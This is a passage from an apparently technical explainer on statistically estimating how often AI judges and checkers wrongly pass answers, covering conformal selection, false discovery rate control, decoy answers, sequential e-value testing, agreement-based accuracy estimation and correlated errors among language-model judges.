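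Testers who want to correct for false passes after many attempts need error rates for the whole procedure. In the example with 100 questions, a checker with 90% specificity on a single answer lets a wrong answer through on 88% of the unsolvable questions, so the procedure's specificity on those questions is 12%. Someone who put the original 90% into the Rogan–Gladen formula would conclude that almost every question had a correct answer. An audit avoids this mistake if the experts sample from the procedure's final answers.

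## Accepting answers while limiting the share of wrong ones

An audit measures precision after a checker has passed answers. Testers can instead set a limit first, such as 10% wrong answers, and accept only as many answers as it allows. The limit applies to the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of wrong answers among those accepted (counted as 0% when none are accepted). Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published the standard procedure in 1995. It doesn't need the base rate, but it does need a p-value for each answer, which testers can calculate by comparing the answer with known wrong answers.

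### Comparing answers with known wrong ones

Testers first score every answer by how likely it looks to be correct. The scores can come from an AI judge or any other program, and they don't have to be accurate. If the scores are uninformative, testers will accept few answers, but the false discovery rate will stay within the limit.

They then score $n$ known wrong answers in the same way. The conformal p-value of a new answer is

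$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of known wrong answers that score at least as high}}{n+1}$$

If a new answer scores higher than all 999 known wrong answers, its p-value is 0.001. If 49 of them score at least as high as the new answer, the p-value is 0.05.

If a new answer is wrong and resembles the known wrong ones, it is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 1,000, so it has a 5% chance of a p-value of 0.05 or less. The formal condition is exchangeability, which means that swapping the new wrong answer with a known one would not change any of the probabilities.

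A p-value is not the probability that an answer is wrong. If 990 of 1,000 answers are wrong, about 10 of the wrong ones will have p-values of 0.01 or less by chance. A list of all answers with p-values that low would be about half wrong, even if it included all 10 correct ones.

### Choosing the cutoff

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure avoids this problem by adjusting the cutoff for the number of answers. If all $m$ answers were wrong, about $mt$ of them would have p-values at or below a cutoff $t$. If $R$ answers have p-values that low, wrong answers should make up at most about $mt/R$ of them. The procedure uses the largest cutoff that keeps $mt/R$ within the limit $\alpha$. To find this cutoff, testers rank the p-values from smallest to largest and find the largest $k$ for which the $k$th p-value is at most $\alpha k/m$. They then accept the first $k$ answers.

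Here is an invented example with 1,000 answers, 999 known wrong answers and a 10% limit.

| Cutoff | Answers at or below it | Expected number if all 1,000 were wrong | Worst-case share of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 20 | 1 | 5% |
| 0.005 | 60 | 5 | 8% |
| 0.007 | 70 | 7 | 10% |
| 0.010 | 78 | 10 | 13% |
| 0.050 | 130 | 50 | 38% |

The testers accept 70 answers. If 900 of the 1,000 are in fact wrong, about 6 of those 70 should be wrong, or 9%.

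The limit holds at any base rate because the procedure assumes a base rate of zero, the worst case. With a base rate of $b$ and a limit of $\alpha$ = 10%, the false discovery rate is about $(1-b)\alpha$, which is 9.9% at a base rate of 1% and 5% at 50%. A low base rate shortens the list of accepted answers, but it can't push the false discovery rate over the limit. Jin and Candès (2022) prove in *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values* that the limit holds for any fixed pattern of right and wrong among the new answers, as long as the testers calculate the p-values from known wrong answers only.

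However, the limit applies to an average over many uses of the procedure, including those that accept nothing. If all 1,000 answers were wrong, the testers would accept none of them about 90% of the time, and the other 10% of the time every answer they accepted would be wrong. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026), which uses decoys to check claims about when language models fail, points out that the false discovery rate in this situation is the chance of reporting anything. So a short list of accepted answers from a system that may never be right deserves less than 90% confidence, and how much less depends on the base rate. The actual share of wrong answers can also be well above its average. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) derives upper bounds on the actual share that hold for all cutoffs at once, so testers can compare several lists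 before choosing one.

### Estimating the share of wrong answers

Assuming that every answer is wrong is too cautious when many are right. John Storey proposed in 2002 to estimate the share of wrong answers from the large p-values. Half of the wrong answers should have p-values above 0.5, while few correct answers should. If 400 of 1,000 p-values are above 0.5, there are probably about 800 wrong answers, or 80%. For any dividing line $\lambda$, the estimate is

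$$\text{share of wrong answers} \approx \frac{\text{number of p-values above } \lambda}{m(1-\lambda)}$$

Some correct answers will also have p-values above 0.5, and the formula counts them as wrong. The estimate that 80% of answers are wrong therefore tends to be too high, and the base rate of correct answers is probably at least 20%.

Testers can use the estimate to accept more answers. If only 80% of answers are wrong, the expected number of wrong answers below any cutoff is 80% of what it would be if every answer were wrong, so a 10% limit works like a 12.5% limit in the original procedure. If only 1% of answers were correct, the gain would be negligible.

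The estimate is also too imprecise to distinguish a base rate of 1% from one of 5%. In the example, chance could shift it by five or six percentage points either way even with unlimited known wrong answers, and by about 17 points with only 99.

### How many known wrong answers it takes

With 99 known wrong answers, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01. At a 10% limit on 1,000 answers, the procedure accepts nothing unless at least 100 answers outscore every known wrong one, or 200 outscore all but one of them, and so on. If the base rate is 1%, only 10 of the 1,000 answers are correct. Accepting a list of 10 requires p-values of 0.001 or less, which takes at least 999 known wrong answers. Accepting a single answer takes at least 9,999.

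The requirement depends on the share of answers that testers hope to accept, not the number. Testers can therefore make the requirement easier to meet by leaving out questions the system has little chance of answering correctly, provided they choose these questions before seeing the scores.

A checker that only passes or fails answers is a poor source of scores, because testers need scores that separate the best answers from the merely good ones. If the checker passes 9 of 99 known wrong answers, every new answer that passes has a p-value of 0.1, and with a 10% limit the procedure accepts nothing unless all 1,000 new answers pass. The main UQ checker passed 11% of wrong exam answers, so the procedure would accept nothing at that limit, however many answers passed.

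### Conformal selection on drugs and language models

This way of choosing answers is called conformal selection. Jin and Candès tried it on a drug discovery problem with a low base rate. About 3% of their 41,127 molecules were active against HIV. They trained a small neural network on 60% of the molecules, used another 20% as known cases, and selected from the remaining 8,200 or so. They averaged the results over 100 random splits.

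| Limit on the false discovery rate | Molecules selected | Inactive molecules among them | Active molecules found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 26 | 9.6% | 8% |
| 20% | 64 | 19.6% | 17% |
| 50% | 240 | 49.5% | 41% |

The limit held each time, but at 10% the procedure missed more than nine in ten of the active molecules. Jin and Candès also tried a simpler approach, selecting every molecule that a standard method labeled active with 90% confidence. About 80% of those molecules were inactive. The 90% was an average over all the molecules, and the method achieved it mainly by giving no definite label to most of them.

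The results in the table come from a version that is less suited to an unknown base rate. It still counts the known wrong cases with scores at least as high, but calculates the p-value by dividing by the number of all known cases instead of only the wrong ones. This makes the p-values smaller, so testers can accept more answers, but the known cases must have the same mix of right and wrong as the new ones. If half of the known answers are wrong, compared with 99% of the new ones, the p-values will be about half as large as they should be, and a 10% limit will allow a false discovery rate of about 20%. Using only the inactive molecules avoids this assumption, and it reduced the number of molecules selected very little here, because nearly all of them were inactive. Jin and Candès still selected about 25 molecules at the 10% limit.

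Gui, Jin and Ren (2024), in *Conformal Alignment*, applied the version that uses all known cases to language models. They had two older models answer trivia questions, and trained a simple statistical model to predict whether an answer was right from signs of uncertainty, such as disagreement among 20 answers to the same question. About half of OPT-13B's answers were wrong, and at a 5% limit the procedure accepted almost none of its answers. At most a quarter of LLaMA-2-13B-chat's answers were wrong, and at the same limit the procedure accepted about half of its correct answers. A few hundred graded answers were enough. Gui and colleagues also tried accepting the answers that a model itself rated at least 95% likely to be correct, with equivalent thresholds for other limits. This exceeded the limits and found fewer of the correct answers.

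Other methods for language models also set their thresholds on graded answers. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) describes COIN, which uses an upper confidence bound on the error rate so that the limit holds with high probability instead of only on average. These methods generally assume that the graded answers have the same mix of right and wrong as the new ones. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) also tunes its thresholds on graded answers, but explicitly claims no guarantee if the new questions differ from the graded ones.

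### Removing doubtful claims

A partly wrong answer may still be useful once its errors are removed. In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) remove the least certain claims from an answer until everything left is correct with a chosen probability, such as 80%.

"Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees" used GPT-4 to split each answer into separate claims, and scored each claim by how often it appeared in five other answers to the same question. The paper used hand-labeled claims from 50 answers in each of three datasets to find, for each answer, the lowest threshold that removed every false claim when claims scoring below it were dropped. If the target is for 80% of new answers to contain no false claims, the threshold for all of them is the 41st lowest of the 50 from the labeled answers.

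Removing about half of the claims from short biographies raised the share of answers with no false claims from about 25% to about 80%. For mathematics problems, removing only about 10% of the claims in GPT-4's answers raised the share by about 15 percentage points. The results varied depending on which labeled answers were sampled, with a standard deviation of about 9 points.

This method works less well for open questions. It counts an empty answer as correct, so it can meet any target by deleting everything. It also needs labeled answers with the same mix of errors as the new ones. Some answers can't be made vaguer: a conjecture is either true or false, and a proof is incomplete without its doubtful step. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) describes Mohri and Hashimoto's scoring as "independent". The scoring checks each claim separately, so a later step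 can remain after the method has deleted the step that supported it.

### Planting wrong answers

If known wrong answers are scarce, testers can make some. Researchers in proteomics, the large-scale study of proteins, have a well-established method for this. They break proteins into fragments called peptides, measure each one with a mass spectrometer, and use software to find the best match in a database of known peptides. To estimate how many matches are wrong, they add decoys, which are peptide sequences that they have reversed or shuffled. Any match to a decoy must be wrong. If a wrong match is as likely to be with a decoy as with a real peptide, the number of decoy matches is a good estimate of the number of wrong matches among the real ones. *Mistle*, a paper on software for this kind of search, gives the formula:

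$$\text{false discovery rate} \approx \frac{\text{decoys accepted}}{\text{real candidates accepted}}$$

If 1,000 real matches and 10 decoy matches score above a threshold, about 1% of those real matches are probably wrong. This estimate doesn't require knowing how many of all the real matches are correct.

Testers could do the same for AI answers by changing a step in a proof so that it no longer works. Suppose they mix 1,000 planted wrong answers with 1,000 real ones, and a checker passes 60 real answers and 3 planted ones. Even if nearly all the real answers are wrong, only about 3 of the 60 that passed, or 5%, should be wrong. Realistic errors are hard to make, though. Changing a number is easy, and *Beyond fabrication* makes its false values with a fixed offset, but an error in a research proof may come from a subtle misunderstanding that runs through the whole argument. If planted errors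 are easier to spot than natural ones, the estimated share of wrong answers will be too low.

The method can also fail in less obvious ways. According to *Fusion Entrapment Enables Unbiased Assessment of False Discovery Rate Control* (Yi and Fu, 2026), some proteomics searches first filter the database, which may remove decoys more or less often than real entries. The remaining decoys then no longer represent the wrong matches. An AI filter that discards planted answers more readily than natural errors would have the same effect.

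Researchers can test the software with a second set of false items, called entrapment sequences. *Mistle*, for example, searches samples of microbial proteins and counts any match that clearly belongs to a human protein as wrong. In *Assessment of false discovery rate control in tandem mass spectrometry analysis*, Wen, Freestone and colleagues (2025) found three versions of this test in use. One was invalid, and another gave only a lower bound on the error rate, so it could not show that the rate was low enough. The published version of the paper adds that many laboratories train a program to re-rank the matches before they apply the limit, which can also make the limit invalid.

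### Testing hypotheses in sequence

For some open questions, AI agents can test an answer against data. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes POPPER, a system that does this for hypotheses such as "gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2". One AI agent proposes something that should be observable if the hypothesis is true, and another writes and runs the analysis, which produces a p-value. The first agent sees only descriptions of the datasets, so it can't choose tests that it already knows will succeed.

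POPPER converts each p-value into an e-value, a number that averages at most 1 if the hypothesis is false, and multiplies the e-values together. For a false hypothesis, the product behaves like the money of a gambler who starts a fair game with $1. She has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching $10, no matter when she decides to stop. So if POPPER accepts a hypothesis once the product reaches 10, it has at most a 10% chance of accepting any given false hypothesis.

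In the ZAP70 example, POPPER converts each p-value to an e-value using $e = 0.5/\sqrt{p}$ and multiplies the e-values together. The first test had a p-value of 1.0, which gives an e-value of 0.5. The second had a p-value of 0.0088, which gives 5.3 and raises the product to about 2.7. The third test did not produce a result and seems to have counted as 0.5. The fourth had a p-value of 0.00047, which raised the product to about 31, so POPPER accepted the hypothesis.

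To measure the error rate, Huang and colleagues shuffled columns of the data to make hypotheses false. With a limit of 10%, POPPER accepted 10.3%, 8.2% and 8.5% of these false hypotheses in three sets of tests, and about 60% of the true ones. Staying near the limit depends on a third AI component, which rejects tests that don't follow from the hypothesis. Without this component, POPPER accepted 13%, 34% and 30% of the false hypotheses. With a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, it accepted 78% of them in one set.

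POPPER limits the chance of accepting any given false hypothesis, but not the share of accepted hypotheses that are false. If only 1% of the hypotheses are true, as few as about 6% of those it accepts could be true. Huang and colleagues leave control of the false discovery rate to future work. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) controls it for claims about how AI models behave, using e-values with a version of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. This procedure accepts $k$ of $m$ hypotheses only if each of the $k$ has an e-value of at least $m/(\alpha k)$. To accept 10 of 1,000 at a 10% limit, each of the 10 would need an e-value of at least 1,000. An e-value of 31, like the one for ZAP70, would be enough only if at least 325 of the 1,000 hypotheses had e-values that high.

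### When new errors are more persuasive

None of these procedures requires the base rate if testers use only known wrong answers, but all of them assume that new wrong answers score like the known ones. In the earlier example, the testers accepted 70 of 1,000 answers. If new wrong answers were five times as likely as known ones to get a very high score, the procedure couldn't distinguish these errors from correct answers. It would loosen the cutoff because of the additional high scores, and the testers would accept about 125 answers, of which about 55 (44%) would be wrong.

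A factor of five is realistic. In Han and colleagues' study, Claude, without the answer key, passed one system's wrong answers four to eight times as often as the other systems' wrong answers. Storey's estimate would also fail. If new wrong answers have p-values above 0.5 only 40% of the time, 1,000 wrong answers will produce 400 such p-values, which gives an estimate of 200 correct answers when there are none.

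Submitting the highest-scoring of 20 independent attempts can cause the same problem, because it raises a wrong answer's chance of getting a p-value of 0.007 or less from 0.7% to about 13%. Testers can correct for this by also choosing each known wrong answer as the highest-scoring of 20 attempts.

Another precaution is to use especially persuasive known wrong answers, such as the UQ answers that passed the AI checker before people rejected them. These answers make the procedure stricter than necessary for ordinary errors, so it accepts fewer answers, but the limit on the share of wrong ones remains valid. A few correct answers mislabeled as wrong would usually have a similar effect, because they would tend to score highly and raise the p-values of new answers.

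But testers can use a wrong answer this way only after someone has shown it is wrong. The errors people find are probably easier to detect than the ones they miss, and an AI judge that makes the same mistakes as people may score the missed errors higher than the ones people find. Jin and Candès say reliable selection may be infeasible when new cases differ from known ones. For open questions, testers can check for such a difference only among new answers that someone later refutes.

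## Estimating accuracy from agreement and disagreement

Every correction so far needs some correctly graded answers. If several judges assess the same answers, testers can sometimes estimate the judges' accuracy and the base rate without them, from how often the judges agree. Instead of graded answers, most of these methods rely on conditional independence, the assumption that judges make their errors independently of one another.

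### Three judges and no answer key

In the simplest model, each judge is as likely to be wrong about a correct answer as about a wrong one. Suppose two judges have accuracies $p$ and $r$. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is $a = pr + (1-p)(1-r)$, which rearranges to

$$2a - 1 = (2p-1)(2r-1)$$

One agreement rate can't determine two accuracies, but three judges form three pairs, which gives three equations for three unknowns. If each pair has an agreement rate $a$ of 82%, $2a-1$ is 0.64. Then $2p-1$, where $p$ is a judge's accuracy, is either 0.8 or −0.8, so the judges are either all 90% accurate or all 10% accurate. The method also works when accuracies differ. For example, agreement rates of 74%, 66% and 62% imply accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%, or of 10%, 20% and 30%.

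Agreement rates alone can't distinguish an accuracy of 90% from one of 10%, because three judges who reversed all their verdicts would agree exactly as often. Testers therefore have to assume that the judges do better than chance. They can then use the accuracy in the Rogan–Gladen formula to estimate the base rate of correct answers. If each judge passes 30% of the answers, an accuracy of 90% implies a base rate of 25%, whereas an accuracy of 10% would imply 75%.

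Emmanouil Platanios and colleagues published a solution of this kind in 2014. Corrada-Emmanuel (2023), in *The logic of NTQR evaluations of noisy AI agents*, objects that it fails when judges have different error rates for correct and incorrect answers, even if their errors are otherwise independent. For example, if three independent judges had the main UQ checker's 34% sensitivity and 89% specificity, and 10% of the answers were correct, each pair would agree about 78% of the time and each judge would pass 13.3% of the answers. From these figures, the simple model would estimate the base rate at just under 1%.

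### Allowing for different error rates

Three judges are still enough if testers use the full pattern of votes instead of only the agreement rates. Suppose three independent judges, each with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, assess 10,000 answers, of which 1,000 are correct.

| Judges who pass the answer | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 512 | 9 | 521 |
| 2 | 384 | 243 | 627 |
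| 1 | 96 | 2,187 | 2,283 |
| 0 | 8 | 6,561 | 6,569 |

Testers see only the last column and which judges passed each answer. Three judges can vote in eight ways, and the eight shares must add up to 100%, so there are seven independent numbers. There are also seven unknowns: the base rate and each judge's sensitivity and specificity.

Corrada-Emmanuel solves these equations exactly. Count a pass as 1 and a fail as 0, and let $c_{ij}$ be the covariance of judges $i$ and $j$, which is how much more often both pass an answer than they would if their verdicts were unrelated. Let $T$ be the corresponding three-way quantity, the average of the product of the three judges' deviations from their own pass rates. The base rate is then

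$$b = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{T}{\sqrt{4c_{12}c_{13}c_{23} + T^2}}\right)$$

In the example, each covariance is 0.0441 and $T$ is about 0.0247, which gives the correct value of 10% for $b$. There is again a mirror-image solution, with a base rate of 90% and judges who are usually wrong.

A precise estimate requires many answers. With 10,000 answers, chance could shift the estimate by about one percentage point either way, and with 1,000 by about three. If the true base rate were 1%, 1,000 answers would still leave a margin of error of more than two points, so testers couldn't distinguish a system right 1% of the time from one right 3% of the time.

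Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the best-known general method in 1979, to estimate the error rates of doctors who had assessed the same patients. In the example, testers could begin by treating the majority vote as the truth, which counts 1,148 answers as correct and gives each judge a sensitivity of 82% and a specificity of 91%. They then use these figures to calculate the probability that each answer is correct, use those probabilities to re-estimate the error rates, and repeat both steps until the numbers stop changing. The estimates settle at a base rate of 10%, a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. The final probability that an answer is correct is 98% if all three judges passed it, 61% if two did, and 4% if only one did. The method can handle more than two possible labels and judges who skip some items, but it can settle on poor estimates if it starts from a bad guess.

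With only two judges, testers can use a second set of answers instead of a third judge, as Siu Hui and Stephen Walter showed for medical tests in 1980. Two judges can vote in four ways, so each set of answers gives three independent numbers, and two sets give six. The six unknowns are the two base rates and the two judges' sensitivities and specificities. Testers could use a set of physics answers and a set of mathematics answers, for example. The base rates must differ, because otherwise the second set adds no new information. Each judge must also have the same error rates on both sets, which is doubtful for AI judges. If wrong proofs in mathematics are more persuasive than wrong derivations in physics, the method will attribute some of the extra passes to the wrong cause.

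With many judges, there is a faster method, which Fabio Parisi and colleagues published in 2014. If errors are independent, the covariance of two judges is

$$c_{ij} = b(1-b)\,J_i J_j$$

where $J$ is Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1). The method finds one number per judge such that the products of these numbers best reproduce the covariances. Those numbers are proportional to the $J$ values, so they rank the judges by balanced accuracy. It is called a spectral method because the numbers come from an eigenvector of the covariance matrix. The covariances alone don't reveal the base rate, because a low base rate with good judges can produce the same covariances as a higher one with worse judges. Finding the base rate takes three-way information, as in the exact solution.

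| Method | What it needs | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Simple agreement formula | Three judges, each equally accurate on correct and wrong answers | Each judge's accuracy and, with the pass rate, the base rate |
| Exact three-judge solution | Three judges | The base rate and each judge's sensitivity and specificity |
| Dawid–Skene | Usually three or more judges | The same, plus a probability for each answer |
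| Hui–Walter | Two judges and two sets of answers with different base rates | Both base rates and each judge's sensitivity and specificity |
| Spectral method | Three or more judges | A ranking of the judges by balanced accuracy |

All five assume that the judges' answers are conditionally independent and that all or most of the judges do better than chance. Corrada-Emmanuel tried the exact solution on trios of simple classifiers that sorted 1,000 items into two groups, 400 in one and 600 in the other. On artificial data with little correlation between errors, the estimate for the first group was 362 items. On census data, one trio's errors were so correlated that the solution contained the square root of a negative number. Another trio produced a possible but poor estimate of 211. An impossible result shows that the assumptions are wrong, but they can also be wrong when the result is possible.

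### What disagreement proves

Some conclusions hold even if the judges' errors aren't independent. If two judges disagree about whether an answer is correct, one of them must be wrong. So if they disagree on 20% of the answers, their error rates add up to at least 20%, and at least one judge is wrong at least 10% of the time. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) extends this reasoning to more than two labels. It uses linear programming, which finds numbers that satisfy a set of linear constraints, to rule out combinations of accuracies that are inconsistent with the observed verdicts.

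He aims to build an alarm for bad judges. The tester chooses a minimum accuracy, and the alarm goes off if no possible answer key would give every judge at least that accuracy. Because the alarm relies only on arithmetic, it should never go off when every judge meets the minimum.

Corrada-Emmanuel tested the idea on 25 comparisons from MT-Bench, a benchmark in which a grader reads two chatbots' answers and decides whether A is better, B is better or they are tied. One grader was the combined vote of the benchmark's authors, who chose A 5 times, B 10 times and a tie 10 times. The other was GPT-4, which chose A 4 times, B 18 times and a tie 3 times. The correct grades could be divided among A, B and ties in 351 ways. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) reports that none of these would allow both graders to be more than 50% accurate on all three grades.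 His other 2025 paper lowers the threshold to 46%.

The counts don't support either figure. Suppose that the correct grades are 6 As, 15 Bs and 4 ties.

| Correct grade | Number | Authors could have right | GPT-4 could have right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is better | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| B is better | 15 | 10 | 15 |
| Tie | 4 | 4 | 3 |

Both graders would then be at least two-thirds accurate on every grade, which is also consistent with how they voted on the individual comparisons. An alarm set at 50% should therefore not have gone off. The counts do rule out both graders being more than two-thirds accurate on every grade. If they were, there could be at most 5 As, 14 Bs and 4 ties, because GPT-4 chose A only 4 times and a tie only 3 times, and the authors chose B only 10 times. That adds up to 23 comparisons, but there were 25.

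Judged against the majority view of human experts, each grader did badly on one of the grades. GPT-4 recognized 1 of 7 ties, and the authors recognized 1 of the 4 cases where A was better. A correctly calculated alarm at 50% would have missed this. Logical tests of this kind can prove that some sets of judges are inadequate, but many inadequate judges will pass them.

Corrada-Emmanuel acknowledges that the alarm can't identify which judge is at fault and can never show that judges who agree are wrong. If every judge gives the same verdict on every answer, their accuracy could be anything from 0% to 100%. The alarm also can't distinguish bad judges from a question that has no correct answer.

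### Challenging a single judge

De Wynter (2025), in *Algorithmically Establishing Trust in Evaluators*, proposes the "No-Data Algorithm", which needs only one judge. It borrows from cryptography, where one party can convince another that it knows a secret by answering random challenges. The algorithm requires a rubric, a list of yes-or-no criteria that determine the correct label. In each round, the judge produces a new example that it claims is similar to the one it is labeling. A verifier then picks a challenge at random, testing either whether the parts of the two examples meet the same criteria or whether the whole rubric gives the same result for both.

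De Wynter calculates that a bluffing judge has a $(1/4)^r$ chance of surviving $r$ rounds, or about 1.6% for three rounds. The chance depends on how well the judge can bluff. A judge that could always prepare for one of the two challenges would have a 1/2 chance of surviving each round, or 12.5% for three rounds.

In one experiment, GPT-4.1 judged whether a chatbot's answers in West Frisian, a language with few labeled datasets, met six criteria. It passed the challenges for about 87% of the answers, and its labels were about 76% accurate. On a second rubric, which represented a task that the judge could not do, it passed for only about 1%, and its accuracy was close to chance. The challenges therefore correctly separated the two tasks, but the pass rates did not measure accuracy. De Wynter had also used human labels to choose the prompts.

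The rubric replaces the answer key, so a judge that faithfully applies a wrong rubric can still pass every challenge. The method therefore suits questions such as whether a reply is in the right language. For an open conjecture, a criterion such as "every step follows from the previous ones" only restates the problem, because the verifier would have to know whether each step follows.

### Ranking systems and judges together

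Testers who only want to compare systems can estimate the quality of the systems and the judges at the same time. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, do this with judges who compare two systems' answers and choose the better one. Each system $i$ has a score $s_i$, and each judge $k$ has a discrimination $\gamma_k$. The probability that the judge prefers system $i$ to system $j$ is

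$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\gamma_k(s_i - s_j)}}$$

If one system's score is 1 higher than another's, a judge with a discrimination of 2 prefers it 88% of the time, and a judge with a discrimination of 0.5 prefers it 62% of the time. A judge with a discrimination of 0 is guessing. The method finds the scores and discriminations that make the observed preferences most likely, so it gives less weight to judges whose choices look random.

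A common older method, the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, treats all judges as equally good. In simulations, its 95% confidence intervals contained the true score less than 95% of the time, and collecting more comparisons made this worse because the intervals narrowed around the wrong values. The new method's intervals contained the true score close to 95% of the time. However, Xu and colleagues generated the simulated data from their own model, with independent judges, so the simulations support the mathematics but don't test whether the model's assumptions hold for real judges.

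The scores can't show how many answers are correct. Adding 10 to every system's score doesn't change the differences between scores, so the predicted preferences stay the same. The best system in a ranking could be right 90% or 1% of the time. Reversing the ranking and making every discrimination negative would fit the data equally well, so the method requires discriminations to be positive.

Xu and colleagues note that a judge's discrimination measures sensitivity to the ranking the method has learned, not to objective correctness. If most of the judges prefer long answers, the method can learn to rank answers by length. It would then give the most weight to the judges most influenced by length, and the least to a judge who checks the mathematics.

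### When judges make the same mistakes

Suppose that all the judges give the same wrong verdict on 10% of the answers and are right about the rest. They always agree, so the agreement formula gives them an accuracy of 100% instead of 90%. Adding independent errors makes the estimate look more realistic but barely more accurate. If each judge also departs independently from the shared verdict on a random 5% of answers, each pair agrees on 90.5% of them. The formula then gives an accuracy of 95%, while the true figure is 86%.

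The effect on the base rate can be much larger. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 answers are correct, and that 99 of the 990 wrong answers are persuasive enough to fool every judge. All the judges pass the same 109 answers. The methods above would estimate a base rate of 10.9% and a precision of 100%, but the true base rate is 1% and the true precision is 9%. Adding more judges of the same kind would not change these estimates.

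Methods that estimate accuracy from agreement divide the answers into the two unobserved groups, or latent classes, that best explain the judges' votes. Testers interpret the groups as "correct" and "wrong", but they could equally be "persuasive" and "unpersuasive". With four or more judges, testers can check whether the covariances between votes fit the formula for independent errors. This may reveal that two judges are unusually similar, but it can't detect an error that all the judges share.

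Shared errors also reduce the value of a second opinion. Two independent passes from 90/90 checkers have a combined likelihood ratio of 9 × 9 = 81. At a base rate of 1%, this raises the odds from 1:99 to 81:99, so an answer that passes both checks has a 45% chance of being correct. The table shows the results for a set of 1,000 answers if the two checkers' verdicts are correlated to the same degree for correct and wrong answers.

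| Correlation between verdicts | Correct answers that pass both | Wrong answers that pass both | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 8.1 | 9.9 | 45% |
| 0.25 | 8.3 | 32.2 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 8.6 | 54.5 | 14% |
| 1 (identical) | 9 | 99 | 8% |

Checkers can make correlated errors even if they have nothing in common, because some wrong answers are harder to catch than others. Suppose that half of the wrong answers are obvious and never pass, while each of the rest has an independent 20% chance of passing each checker. Each checker still passes 10% of wrong answers, but 2% of wrong answers now pass both checkers instead of 1%, and precision falls from 45% to 29%.

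More judges can't fully compensate for this. If every judge accepts the same 1% of wrong answers, and the base rate of correct answers is also 1%, then about half of the answers they all accept will be wrong, however many judges there are.

### Shared errors among language models

Language models make many of the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards, one with 349 models and the other with 71. They counted how often two models that both answered a question incorrectly had chosen the same wrong option.

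| Leaderboard | Same wrong option, on average | Expected if models chose wrong options at random |
|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 42% | 13% |
| HELM | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company or with the same design shared more errors. Pairs of accurate models also shared more errors than pairs of weak ones, even after Kim and colleagues adjusted for company and design. Choosing the best models from different companies therefore doesn't guarantee that their errors will be independent.

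Some of this overlap may come from the questions. One wrong option is often more tempting than the others, and if the official answer is wrong, good models that answer correctly will be counted as agreeing on an error. The figures don't directly measure how often two judges pass the same wrong answer, but a judge that would have given that answer itself will probably pass it. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for grading others, the scores were too high for models less accurate than that one and too low for more accurate ones.

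Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models are after adjusting for their accuracy. By the simple agreement formula, two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. The adjusted score is the share of the remaining 18% on which the models also agree, so a pair that agreed on 91% of questions would score 0.5. The full measure, CAPA, also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model gives to each option. Among 130 models, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers.

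Goel and colleagues also found that judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 67% of the time. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, the smaller Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%. The preference for similar models remained after adjusting for accuracy and also appeared across model families, so excluding a judge's own company from a ranking may not be enough to remove the bias.

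These studies used models that are now old, but a more recent result follows the same pattern. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If the errors had been independent, a majority vote of 15 models that were each right only 70% of the time would have been right about 95% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but nobody could tell which one without an answer key. The failed majority vote does not establish the paper's conclusion that no method of combining the answers without a key could recover this knowledge. A method that gave more weight to better models might at least have matched the best one.

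*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models it studied got wrong. On some of them, all 37 models chose the same one of the nine wrong options. An agreement-based method would give these answers its highest confidence.

The prompt can also create agreement. For *AgentJudgeBench*, Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026) had six AI judges grade AI agents' plans for using software tools, scoring each aspect of a plan 0, 0.5 or 1. On average, pairs of judges gave the same score 79.1% of the time when they had a correct plan for reference and 92.6% of the time when they didn't. Agreement was still higher without the reference after an adjustment for chance.

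Verma and colleagues attribute the extra agreement to the prompt, which told judges to give full marks by default when they had no reference. If the scores had been simple passes and fails, the agreement formula would have put the judges' accuracy at about 96% without the reference and 88% with it. But as the tasks got harder, the judges' scores matched less closely with those of a program that knew the correct plan, and this decline was about one and a half times as steep without the reference. On the hardest tasks, combining all six judges without a reference gave a 79.5% match with the program, compared with 79.8% for the best single judge.

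Testers can reduce the problem by combining checks that are likely to fail in different ways, such as an AI judge, a numerical test and a human reader, instead of repeating one check. They can also measure shared errors on stand-in questions, by counting how often two judges pass the same wrong answer, and use that figure instead of multiplying the separate error rates. This assumes that the overlap is the same on open questions. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on the harder questions in their datasets, which somewhat supports this assumption, but all of those questions had known answers. Also, if models keep becoming more alike as they improve, an overlap measured on one generation of judges will be too low for the next.

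## Scoring answers against other answers

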